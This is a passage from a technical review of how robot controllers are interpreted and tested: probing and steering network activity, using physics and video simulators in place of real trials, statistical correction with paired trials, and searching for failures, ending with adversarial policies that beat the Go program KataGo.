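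In recordings, activity in the core typically varied over 1 to 10 seconds, and in the movement layers over fractions of a second. This suggested that the core tracks the task while the other layers control individual movements. Merel and colleagues tested this with lesions in the ball task. They held units at their average activity between the two touches, which is less likely than setting them to zero to disrupt the network for irrelevant reasons. When they held 64 of the 128 units in the last movement layer, the rat could no longer perform the spinning jump it normally used to reach the ball. When they held units in the core, it still jumped but sometimes missed.

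They also copied the average activity from a spin into the network at other times. This sometimes made the rat spin, but only if its posture allowed it, and it worked more reliably when they copied the activity in close to the motor output. The lesion experiments covered two trained networks and a few repeated movements in one task. The results support the proposed division of labour but don't show how much of the rat's other behaviour it explains.

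Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, looked for internal differences between a sturdy and a fragile controller for a simulated four-legged robot. The two had the same design, including a memory of 256 numbers, but the sturdy one was trained on sequences of 16 time steps and the fragile one on sequences of 4. The sturdy one reliably recovered from sideways shoves of 3 to 3.5 times the robot's weight, depending on the direction, and the fragile one from shoves of 1.5 to 2.5 times that weight.

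The network computes the next content of its memory as F(h, x), where h is the current content and x is the sensor input. A fixed point is a state for which h = F(h, x), so the memory stays there as long as the input is constant. Small deviations shrink near a stable fixed point, while deviations in at least one direction grow near an unstable one. With sensor inputs at zero, the sturdy controller had three fixed points, one of them unstable, and the fragile controller had seven, four of them unstable. When told to stand still with no sensor input, the robot balanced quietly under the sturdy controller but kept stepping on the spot under the fragile one.

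The researchers also pushed the activity in the sturdy controller's memory while the robot walked. A push along the path the activity was already following shifted the rhythm of the steps. The same push had almost no effect when the activity was moving at right angles to it. Either way, the activity returned to normal within half a stride. The robot with the fragile controller kept walking when they set the controller's memory to zero, which suggests that this controller relied more on its current sensor readings.

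These experiments show that the memory affects the timing of the gait. They are weak evidence that extra unstable points make a controller fragile, because Rush and colleagues analysed only one trained network of each kind. Training with another seed might have given a different result.

### Plans inside a puzzle-solving network

In the fullest use of probing and setting activity in this line of work, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without a built-in procedure for looking ahead. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 grid and can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. The network played well, but it might have done so by using many rules of thumb. The researchers counted it as planning only if it formed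 possible sequences of actions, evaluated their consequences and used them to choose its moves.

The network has three layers, and each stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict in which direction the network would next push a box off a given square: up, down, left, right or never. Writing g for the 32 numbers, the probe calculates a score for each answer k,

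score(k) = w(k) · g

and chooses the answer with the highest score. The five lists w(k) contain only 160 weights between them. A more powerful probe might solve part of the puzzle itself, in which case its success would reveal little about the network. The researchers also trained probes on the picture of the board alone, and these did much worse.

Together, the predictions for all squares usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. Sometimes the routes changed before the network had moved a box along them. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait for five moves at the start, which gave it 15 extra rounds of calculation.

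The researchers then used the probes to change the network's behaviour. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The network normally took the short route. The researchers added the probe's list of numbers for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the list for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route.

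| Layer changed | Player's route, probe's lists | Player's route, random lists | Box's route, probe's lists | Box's route, random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random lists changed the activity by about the same amount and sent the player along the long route in about 30% of cases, so part of the 90% or more must come from disruption of any kind. The remaining effect is still large and is strong evidence that the stored routes influence the moves. The evidence that the network evaluates its routes is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a better route replaced a poor one. The percentages come from levels designed for this change, so they do not show what share of the network's ordinary moves depends on these routes.

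### Inside vision-language-action models

The Sokoban network stores its numbers in the same 8 by 8 arrangement as the board. Vision-language-action models have no comparable map, so researchers usually look for directions in the activity, meaning patterns across many units that vary together. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found such directions for properties like speed and changed them while the model was running, without retraining it. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) distinguishes reading a feature with a linear formula from steering it by adding a linear correction. A feature can be any measurable property of the behaviour, such as the type of grasp.

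Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, report that such methods have changed how fast a robot moves, how high it lifts and which object it picks. Their own study covered five vision-language-action models and over 420,000 trials, nearly all in simulation. It gives clear examples of how each method can mislead.

Their probes identified the type of instruction from the activity of all five models with over 99% accuracy. But OpenVLA-OFT, as described earlier, often succeeds with no instruction, and when Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. So the networks encoded the type of instruction, but the robots often did not use that information. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tries to find where π0.5 and another model process changes in wording by copying activity between runs.

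Lesions, which switch off part of a network, had effects ranging from total failure to none. Switching off any single layer of a model called X-VLA reduced its success to 0% on every group of tasks, which shows only that the model needs all its layers. When Grant and colleagues instead switched off one feature at a time, 28% to 92% of the combinations of feature and task showed no effect, probably because the networks store the same information in several features.

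The researchers found these features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activity as a sum of a few patterns (here at most 64) from a large collection. A common measure of an autoencoder's quality is how much of the variation in the activity it reproduces, but a high score does not mean that the patterns explain the network's behaviour. For π0.5, one autoencoder reproduced over 95% of the variation, yet when the researchers put the reproduced activity back into the network, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. This autoencoder had averaged the activity over the 50 commands in a chunk, which removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing.

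In the main large-scale experiment, the researchers recorded a model's activity during one task, then gave the model a different scene and instruction and replaced part of its activity with the recording at every step. They compared the resulting commands with those for each task. The table leaves out moments when the commands resembled those for both tasks about equally.

| Model | Pairs of runs | Success on the requested task | Commands closer to the recorded task |
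|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% |

Grant and colleagues conclude that the networks contain motions tied to fixed places, which they replay regardless of the scene. The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages make it look. For π0.5, the researchers inserted recorded activity at layers 16 and 17 of the 18-layer part that generates the motions. Very little calculation remains after those layers, so the new picture could hardly influence the commands. Replaying a recording there would be expected to give a figure near 100% whether or not the network normally takes account of where objects are. The figure also depends heavily on the measure used. For GR00T N1.5, it is 57.0% when calculated from the commands and 6.7% from the gripper's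 velocity.

The same problem affects a test on a real arm. When researchers put activity recorded during another task into the network, the arm did that task instead of the requested one in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random changes of the same size produced this in 1 of 48 trials. The researchers then moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, and the arm went to the recorded place in all 50 trials. Without the recorded activity, the arm went to the object's new place, so this controller could adjust to the move in normal operation. Trials that move the objects without changing the network's activity are better evidence about when a robot reaches for a remembered place.

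SmolVLA has one part that processes pictures and text and another that generates motions. Inserting recorded activity into the motion part made the commands follow the recorded task 78.6% of the time, and the arm reached for the wrong places. Inserting it into the other part made the commands follow the recorded task 25.6% of the time, and the arm mostly stalled. In four of the five models, a specific change to the part that processes text could also restore the requested task when there was no instruction, while random changes of the same size could not. These results support the view that one part selects the task and the other generates the movement.

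### The microprocessor test

Even careful use of these methods may fail to explain a system. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They studied a simulated 6502 chip the way neuroscientists study a brain. Engineers completely understand the 6502, which was used in early home computers and game consoles. The researchers treated three video games it ran, including Donkey Kong, as its behaviours.

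When Jonas and Kording switched off the chip's transistors one at a time, some proved necessary for one game but not for the others. Each transistor has a small part in general operations such as addition, and a game fails if its program needs that operation. Researchers who saw the same result in an animal might have concluded that they had found a brain area specialised for one game. The activity of some transistors also followed the brightness of the picture, although they had no direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

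Merel and colleagues call this supposed failure partly a misdirection. They argue that neuroscientists developed their methods for brains, and that a chip may not be organised in the way those methods assume. They also tested the methods on a system with a known answer. They used the rat's recorded activity and behaviour to recover the division between predicting rewards and producing movements that they had built into its training. This is only a partial reply, because they knew about the division beforehand and had built the two parts as separate modules.

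A better defence is that the microprocessor test counts most against lesions and correlations collected without a prior hypothesis. Bush and colleagues first guessed what a network playing Sokoban might need to store, then predicted which route it would take after a particular change. A chance correlation is unlikely to yield a correct prediction of this kind. But the method depends on guessing correctly what the network stores, which is much harder for a robot that folds laundry.

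### Predicting something new

An internal finding is useful to a tester if it predicts what the robot will do in conditions that were not used to make the finding. Fitzpatrick's finding predicted that if the agent responds to width, it should avoid a wide circle, and this prediction could have failed. A probe that sorts old trials into successes and failures may only detect whether the gripper is empty, and in that case it can be very accurate without helping anyone predict the next failure.

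Grant and colleagues list three predictions of their account. One is that robots will fail if objects move away from their positions in training, but earlier benchmarks had already shown this, and their own robot arm adjusted when they moved the object. A more useful prediction is that training on more varied data should make it harder to override a network with recorded activity. When they used a tenth of the demonstrations, it made no difference. But this tests the amount of data rather than its variety, and a hundred demonstrations with the mug in one place may be no more varied than ten.

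A developer can check whether an internal finding is useful by testing its predictions in new trials. Suppose a pattern of activity seems to precede dropped glasses in five kitchens. The developer writes down the pattern and a threshold, then runs the robot in five other kitchens and counts how many drops the pattern predicts and how many false alarms it gives. The developer should also test a simple rule based on something visible, such as how far the glass stands from its usual place, on the same trials. If the visible rule predicts the drops equally well, the pattern adds nothing to the prediction, even if it shows up clearly in the recordings.

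Such a check applies only to the set of weights tested. Cliff and colleagues evolved C1 and C2 with the same procedure and scoring rule, but unit 2, the switch in C1, does not have that role in C2. A developer who retrains a controller should therefore repeat the experiments before relying on the old explanation.

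## When simulated trials can stand in for real ones

Repeating hundreds of trials after every change to a controller can take weeks on a real robot. In a simulation, a computer calculates how the robot and the objects move, draws the camera pictures and passes them to the controller. It can put every object back in exactly the same place, and a dangerous movement can't hurt anyone. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) reports that one copy of its simulator, running on a consumer graphics card, is seven times faster than real trials, and a developer can run many copies at once. However, simulated trials are only useful if their results predict something about the real robot.

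### Where simulators go wrong

Contact is the hardest part of the physics to simulate. Abuelsamen explains that a finger can push an object but not pull it, so the equations of motion change form whenever a contact begins or ends. For a rod sliding on rough ground, the usual equations sometimes have no solution or several. Simulators therefore solve the equations approximately and let objects sink into each other slightly, to a depth that depends on a softness setting someone chooses.

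Whoever builds the simulation also has to supply the weight and friction of every object. Li and colleagues looked up typical densities of materials, in some cases by asking a language model, and chose friction values to suit the material. The simulated camera images may lack shadows and reflections. Timing differs too, because a simulator can pause while the controller computes its next command, whereas real objects keep moving. The robot's joints are also difficult to copy. When Li and colleagues gave a simulated arm the stiffness settings of the real one and replayed recorded commands, the arm missed a Coke can that the real arm had picked up.

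### Randomising what the simulator gets wrong

For controllers trained by artificial evolution, *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) proposes a remedy that takes less work than making the simulation more accurate. The developer chooses a few features of the robot and its surroundings that are sufficient for the task, and models them roughly. The program varies these features slightly from trial to trial, so that only controllers that tolerate small errors score well. It varies everything else so much that a controller that depends on any of it cannot score well consistently.

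The variation has to be between trials. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and others had added the same extra noise to every trial. Some controllers evolved to make use of the noise, and failed on the real robot, which had less of it.

Jakobi first tested the method on a robot 5.8 cm across in a T-shaped maze. A lamp shone from one side of the first corridor, and at the junction the robot had to turn towards the side where the lamp had been. His simulation modelled the two corridors separately, without a junction. It moved the robot along the first corridor, then placed it in the middle of the second, facing the wall. The robot now had a wall behind it, where the real maze had an opening. The program therefore made the sensor readings from that part of the wall high in some trials, low in others and random in others, so that controllers evolved to ignore them.

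The simulation took about 300 lines of code. Four hours of computing replaced 17 months of trials on a real robot. The resulting controller did the task in all 60 real trials. Twenty of those trials were in a corridor 11 cm wide, although the simulated corridors had all been at least 13 cm wide.

In the second experiment, a robot with a camera had to drive to a white triangle on a black wall and not to a white square beside it, while lamps overhead flickered at different rates. Jakobi modelled almost nothing about the light. On a brightness scale from 0 to 15, points on either shape were set between 14 and 15, points elsewhere on the wall were set between 0 and 13, and points on the floor or ceiling could take any value. Within these ranges, the brightness changed over time in some simulated trials, changed with the robot's direction in others, and stayed constant in the rest. The real robot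 reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials. Earlier controllers, which had evolved on the real robot, were about 80% reliable in good light and failed completely under the flickering lamps. The improvement was not all due to simulation, because Jakobi also switched to another type of network after the old type had repeatedly failed to evolve in his simulation.

A controller evolved this way cannot learn to use anything helpful that the developer left out of the simulation, and if the simulation varies too much, no reliable controller evolves. The developer also has to know which few facts the simulation needs, which is much easier for recognising a triangle on a wall than for mopping up spilt milk.

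Jakobi's simulations also cannot measure how often a controller will succeed. He judged a controller only by whether it did the task on the real robot, and did not compare simulated success with real success. A tester usually receives a finished controller that learned from real recordings and may rely on anything in them. To predict its behaviour, the simulation must be accurate about whatever the controller relies on, which the tester may not know.

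### How accurate the simulation must be

How accurate a simulation must be depends on what the tester wants to know. To choose between two versions of a controller, the tester only needs the better one to score higher in simulation. To predict how much a new lamp will lower the success rate, the tester needs the simulated drop to match the real one, but an error that shifts the simulated rate equally under the old and new lamps cancels out. To tell a buyer how often the robot succeeds, the tester needs the simulated success rate to match the real one.

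Different statistics test these uses. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the controllers and is 1 if the order is the same in simulation and reality. Li and colleagues introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which also considers how much misordered controllers differ in real success rate. A controller's rank violation is the largest difference in real success rate between it and any controller that the simulation wrongly ranks above or below it. The MMRV is the average of these violations over all controllers, and 0 is best. Pearson's correlation r is 1 if the simulated results rise in a straight line with the real ones. The calibration error is the average gap between simulated and real success rates.

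An example with invented success rates shows how these measures can disagree:

| | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 80% | 40% | 78% |
| Controller B | 60% | 30% | 56% |
| Controller C | 56% | 28% | 60% |
| Controller D | 20% | 10% | 22% |
| Spearman's rank correlation | | 1 | 0.8 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.02 |
| Pearson's correlation | | 1 | 0.99 |
| Calibration error | | 27 points | 3 points |

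Simulator 1 halves every success rate, yet it scores perfectly on every measure except the last. It would also halve the effect of a new lamp, so simulated effects can correlate highly with real ones and still be the wrong size. Simulator 2 reverses the order of B and C, which lowers Spearman's correlation considerably but hardly matters to a developer, because the two are almost equally good.

Correlations are also unreliable when there are few controllers. *H2RBench* (2026), which compares four training methods on each task, therefore pools its results across 16 combinations of method and task. But a simulator that can distinguish easy tasks from hard ones may produce a high pooled correlation even if it can't rank the methods on any single task.

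### Simulated copies of real test sites

Li and colleagues built a set of simulated scenes called SIMPLER to test controllers that had learned from real recordings. To make the simulated arm move like the real one, they replayed recorded commands and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the two arms' paths matched. They also pasted photographs of the real room behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.

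They then ran six controllers on three groups of tasks, both in simulation and on a real robot. For comparison, they also tried ranking the controllers by their errors in predicting recorded commands, and by their average success in scenes with randomised appearance:

| How the controllers were ranked | MMRV | Pearson's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on recorded data | 0.375 | 0.308 |
| Scenes with randomised appearance | 0.143 | 0.778 |
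| Scenes matched to the real site | 0.056 | 0.924 |

Randomised scenes worked less well here, probably because these controllers, unlike Jakobi's, had not learned to ignore the variations. The matched scenes ranked the controllers well, but the test was fairly easy. One of the six controllers came from the start of its training and another from 15% of the way through, so some of the differences in real performance were large. Developers usually have to choose between versions that are much closer in performance.

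SIMPLER also predicted how some changes in appearance would affect success. Unfamiliar plain colours on the table lowered success by 4% on the real robot and 2% in simulation, and unfamiliar patterns lowered it by 25% and 24%. In simulation, a controller called Octo-Base was also more sensitive than another controller to the arm's colours. Octo-Base's success rate was 0% with the simulated arm's original colours and 29.3% with one of the matched versions. When the researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance again dropped more. Because the simulated result came first, this is better evidence than a correlation calculated afterwards.

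The success rates themselves were less accurate. On the drawer tasks, simulated and real rates differed by about 14 points on average, even in the best-matched scenes. Varying the can's weight and the friction of the gripper and drawers changed success rates by up to 15%, although the simulated results agreed well with the real ones overall. A simulated rate can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to physics, such as the fixed time limit in the Toyota study's simulator. Improving only part of a scene can make the ranking worse. In a comparison of only three controllers, matching the background and the drawer but not the arm raised the MMRV from 0.087 to 0.142, and matching the arm too lowered it to 0.050.

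Simulated results that match real ones for one controller may not match for another. *AutoEval* (2025) found that results in SIMPLER sometimes matched real results well, but that a controller called Open-π0 did very poorly at putting an eggplant in a simulated sink and often succeeded at the same task with a real sink and eggplant. Controllers may react differently to the simulation's remaining errors.

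SIMPLER covers mostly rigid objects and fixed cameras, and people had to build its scenes by hand. Newer systems such as *SimFoundry* (2026) generate scenes automatically. Yang and colleagues report that rebuilding a real scene from video can take about an hour, while their own program makes a scene within minutes by having a language model arrange objects from a catalogue and then checking that nothing falls over. The best controller they tested, π0.5, had learned only from real recordings and succeeded in 28% of trials on their 120 tasks. It reached 96.9% on LIBERO, the simulated benchmark described earlier. Neither figure can be taken as its success rate in a home. Yang and colleagues report that results on their benchmark as a whole correlate with those on a real-world one, which supports using their benchmark to rank controllers but not to estimate their success rates.

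### Video models as simulators

A simulator can also be a neural network that has learned from video. It takes the current camera pictures and the robot's planned movements and generates the next pictures. The controller responds to these with new commands, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to specify the weight or friction of a towel, but the generated towel may move in ways that break the laws of physics.

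Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether simulated trials could stand in for real ones in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They further trained Veo, Google's video generator, on robot recordings until it could produce matching views for all four of a robot's cameras. They then compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a Gemini Robotics controller. In 80 combinations of scene and instruction that resembled the training data, Veo ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low.

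The researchers also used an image editor to change the scenes, adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. They built the same scenes in the laboratory for comparison. For the best version of the controller, Veo correctly predicted that the toys would lower the success rate the least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object the most. The MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation 0.86, but the predicted success rates were again too low. The correlation also comes from only four kinds of change, and four unrelated pairs of numbers would give one at least this strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven.

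The generated videos can suggest why a robot fails. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the simulated robot reached for a banana, a more familiar object. But the videos also contain errors that no physics program would make. In one, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling something else. The model was especially poor at simulating contact with small objects, and each run lasted only eight seconds. Longer runs are harder because the model generates each picture from its own earlier ones, so mistakes accumulate. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) shows other video models in which the robot's position drifts and fine details disappear over time, and presents a model that stays stable for longer.

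### Correcting simulated trials with a few real ones

A simulator with wrong success rates can still help to estimate the real one. The tester draws some starting situations at random, runs each of them both on the robot and in simulation, and runs many more in simulation only. Suppose the 50 paired trials turn out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Simulation succeeds | Simulation fails |
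|---|---|---|
| **Real robot succeeds** | 36 | 4 |
| **Real robot fails** | 4 | 6 |

The real robot succeeded in 40 of the 50 paired trials (80%). It succeeded in 36 of the 40 trials (90%) where the simulation succeeded, and in 4 of the 10 (40%) where the simulation failed. Suppose the simulation succeeds in only 70% of a very large number of other starts, compared with 80% of the paired ones. The paired starts were then easier than average, and a better estimate of the real success rate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%.

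The general formula, which also works for graded scores, is

estimate = real average − c · (simulated average on the paired starts − simulated average on all starts)

Here c is 0.5, which gives 80% − 0.5 × 10% = 75% again. If the simulator is too pessimistic by the same amount everywhere, the error cancels in the brackets.

To find the best c, write σ for the standard deviation of the real results, s for that of the simulated results, and r for the correlation between the real and simulated results of the same start. With n pairs and unlimited simulation, the variance of the estimate is

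(σ² − 2c·r·σ·s + c²·s²) / n

This is smallest when c = r·σ/s, and then equals σ²(1 − r²)/n. Without simulation it would be σ²/n, so n paired trials do the work of n/(1 − r²) real ones. The table above has r = 0.5. For 50 paired trials:

| Correlation r | Equivalent number of real trials |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 67 |
| 0.7 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 263 |

The r in this table is a correlation across single trials of one controller, while the correlation that Li and colleagues report is across the average success rates of different controllers. A simulator can rank controllers perfectly and still be unable to predict which starting conditions will lead to failure. In that case, r is near 0 and the simulated trials add almost nothing.

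*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies a version of this method, called prediction-powered inference, to robot trials. It points out that a tester can run the simulation only on a copy of the real scene. Every mistake in the copy lowers r.

Simulation can save very few real tests. *Sim2Val* (2025) measured how closely a four-legged robot kept to its commanded walking speed, using 200 pairs of real and simulated tests and 400 more simulated ones. The correlation was only 0.07, so even unlimited simulation would have lowered the variance by just 0.5%. A formula that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed, learned from 50 of the pairs, raised the correlation to 0.62. This would lower the variance by 38% if simulation were unlimited and no pairs were used to learn the formula, but the reported variance fell by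 6%, from 2.048 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.926 × 10⁻⁵. *Sim2Val* equates this with 38% more real tests, but if the variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, 13 more real tests (6.5%) would have achieved the same reduction.

Automating real trials may save evaluators more time than simulation does. *AutoEval* reports that its system, which runs real trials without constant supervision, cut evaluators' time by over 99%. But the robot still needs as many hours, and the method works only for tasks where a machine can reset the scene and judge success.

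The correction's usual confidence interval can also be too narrow if the tester estimates c from only a handful of pairs. Snyder and colleagues note that existing methods for combining real and simulated trials estimate the performance of one controller and do not address comparisons between two.

### Conditions that nobody has tried on a real robot

The correction works only for the conditions that the paired trials covered. Fifty pairs from bright kitchens don't show how large the simulator's errors are in dark ones. Every correlation and MMRV in this section has the same limit, because researchers can calculate them only where they have real results. But people most want simulation for conditions with no real results, such as a child reaching for the pan the robot is holding.

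Choromanski and colleagues partly got around this problem. In one generated video, a robot told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The researchers rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes. These tests confirmed two predicted accidents, which is useful when searching for failures, but they do not show how many accidents the video model would miss. To estimate that, testers would also have to rebuild a random sample of scenes in which the model predicted no accident.

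A simulator can be unreliable for new controllers as well as new conditions. Even if it ranked earlier controllers correctly, it may give misleading results for one that relies on different cues, as SIMPLER did for Open-π0. Developers who use a simulator to choose among many versions will also tend to pick those that benefit from its errors, so they should retest the chosen versions on real robots.

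The gift-paper experiment suggests a way to test a simulator beyond the conditions used to build it. Testers can write down its predictions for new rooms, objects or controllers, then run real trials on a random selection of them. If the predictions hold, testers have more reason to trust the simulator in similar cases. But ten correct predictions for ordinary kitchens are only weak evidence that it will be right about a kitchen where a pan is on fire.

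## Searching for failures

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, but if the tester picks scenarios at random, nearly all the trials will be ordinary. Suppose a robot drops a pan only if the handle is wet, the handle points away from the robot and somebody reaches across the table. If each condition occurs independently in one trial out of 20, all three occur together in one trial out of 8,000. A tester who runs 1,000 random trials has only a 12% chance of seeing the robot drop the pan.

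Scenarios that resemble a failing one often fail too, or come close. A search takes advantage of this:

1. A program chooses a scenario, such as the positions of the objects and the movements of a person.
2. It runs the controller in that scenario, usually in simulation.
3. It scores how close the run came to failure.
4. It uses the scores so far to choose the next scenario, then goes back to step 2.

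### Why a graded score helps

Suppose a robot crosses a warehouse at 0.75 m/s, and its controller does not react to people who approach from the side. A person walks across its route at right angles, at 1 m/s, and reaches the crossing point T seconds after the start. The robot gets there after 37.2 s. If both keep moving steadily, the smallest gap between them in metres is

0.6 · |T − 37.2| − 0.3

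where 0.3 allows for the size of the robot and the person. They collide if the result is negative, which happens only for T between 36.7 and 37.7.

The tester doesn't know this formula and can only run trials with T between 0 and 100. The search below tries six evenly spaced values, then repeatedly tries one value on each side of the best so far, halving the distance each time.

| Runs | T (s) | Smallest gap (m) | Pass/fail result |
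|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 22.0, 10.0, 1.4, 13.4, 25.4, 37.4 | All pass |
| 7–8 | 30, 50 | 4.0, 7.4 | Both pass |
| 9–10 | 35, 45 | 1.0, 4.4 | Both pass |
| 11–12 | 32.5, 37.5 | 2.5, collision | Pass, fail |

The twelfth run ends in a collision. Random guessing would take 100 runs on average to find one. With only pass/fail results, the first eleven runs would all look the same, and the tester would have no reason to try 37.5 next rather than 83.

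For more complicated requirements, the score can come from signal temporal logic, described earlier, which measures how far a run was from breaking a rule. But a graded score can also keep a search near scenarios that almost fail but never do. If the robot always stops 0.2 m short of people in front of it, the search may keep trying small variations of that scenario and never test a person approaching from the side. Many searches therefore start from several different scenarios or favour ones unlike those already tried.

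### Three kinds of search

| Method | What the tester must supply | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation on a graded score | The settings to vary and a score | The worst scenario found |
| Adaptive stress testing | The possible disturbances and how likely each one is; a graded score helps | A likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure |
| Training an opponent | A fixed copy of the controller to practise against, and a lot of computing | An opponent that responds to the controller's actions |

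All of these search methods can be run without the controller's weights. The warehouse search uses optimisation. It finds a collision but does not show whether people ever walk that way.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a prototype system that helps aircraft avoid each other. At each step of a simulated run, a search program chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's next movement. It receives a reward of ln p, where p is the probability of that disturbance. Since

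ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … = ln(p₁ · p₂ · …)

the run with the highest total is the most probable one. To make the program look for failures, a run that ends without one gets a penalty. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) gives this penalty two parts, a constant and an optional graded term that distinguishes near misses from uneventful runs.

For example, a car might hit a pedestrian who sprints into the road (probability 0.00001), or one who pauses (0.1), steps back (0.05) and then crosses (0.2). The log probabilities add up to −11.5 for the sprint and −6.9 for the hesitation, so the program ranks the hesitation higher, as it is 100 times more likely.

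A good graded score may be hard to construct. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out that without one, a program rewarded for choosing likely disturbances can learn to choose only ordinary events and so avoid failures. Their program saves situations it has reached and explores further from them. It found collisions between a simulated car and a pedestrian in scenarios where other reinforcement learning methods failed to find them, and it did so without using the distance between the car and the pedestrian.

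The result is only as reliable as the probabilities the tester supplies. People can estimate how often pedestrians hesitate by watching them, but the likelihood of a particular pattern of errors in a camera picture is harder to estimate. The probability of the sequence the search finds is also lower than the total probability of failure, because other sequences lead to failure too.

Lee also describes a version that compares two systems and looks for disturbances that make one fail but not the other. A developer could use it to find out what an update has broken.

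### Pendulums that never settle

Even on simple tasks, a controller with a good average score can sometimes behave badly. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) studied controllers for two standard simulated tasks. In the first, a weak motor has to swing up a pendulum and hold it upright. In the second, a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it by moving along a track. For each task they trained a large network by reinforcement learning, then fitted a small network and short formulas to its behaviour. They also tested a formula that other researchers had published for the pendulum.

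They measured each pendulum controller by its average penalty over 100 random starts. They then changed one detail of the simulator, so that each step updated the pendulum's angle using its old speed instead of its new speed.

| Pendulum controller | Average penalty in the training simulator | Average penalty in the changed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Large network | 149 | 138 |
| Network with 10 units | 157 | 304 |
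| Published formula | 150 | 703 |
| One of the researchers' formulas | 165 | 659 |

To find the causes, the researchers used an evolutionary program to search for the starting states that led to the highest total penalty. They used a second program to look for an exact cycle near each bad run and try to prove that it exists, using interval calculations like those described earlier for verifiers. The proofs rule out rounding errors as the cause of a cycle. Under the published formula, the pendulum can spin forever in the changed simulator, turning once every 1.4 s. One of the researchers' own formulas allowed endless cycles even in the training simulator.

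For the large pendulum network, the search found no stable cycles, and the worst start had a penalty of 426. The large cart network had endless cycles, but these were only small wobbles. With the time step halved and a similar change to the update rule, the search also found runs in which the cart kept gaining speed, although the average over 100 random starts was as good as before. For this search, the researchers had switched off the rule that normally ends a run when the cart leaves the track.

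Cyranka and colleagues do not estimate what share of starting states leads to a bad motion. In one test in the training simulator, the published formula brought the pendulum upright from all 100 random starts. In the changed simulator, the average penalty more than quadrupled, so bad motions must have been fairly common.

One of the worst results shows why testers should look closely at what a search finds. With one formula, the penalty reached 9,870 over 1,000 steps, exactly the penalty for hanging straight down the whole time. The formula commands no force when the pendulum hangs perfectly still, but it would amplify the slightest movement into a swing, so a real pendulum would not stay there.

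Controllers that people can read did worst here, even though they are easier to check. Cyranka and colleagues suggest that robustness increases with the number of weights, but results from a few controllers on two small tasks are weak evidence for a general rule.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

A trained opponent can adapt to what the controller does, which a fixed scenario can't. The best-known example is from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it searches possible continuations before each move. With about 4,000 search steps per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

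The researchers trained an opponent by letting it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could ask KataGo's network what it would do in any position, but could not see its weights. It soon won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, by tricking it into ending the game too early. The researchers added a hand-written rule to prevent this and trained a new opponent against the repaired program. This one lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won

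- all 1,048 games against the repaired program without search;
- 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%) when the repaired program used 4,096 search steps per move;
- 72% of games against the original KataGo with 10 million search steps per move.

Training the opponents took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. They beat KataGo only by exploiting specific weaknesses, and otherwise play so poorly that human amateurs beat them. The ring strategy also worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

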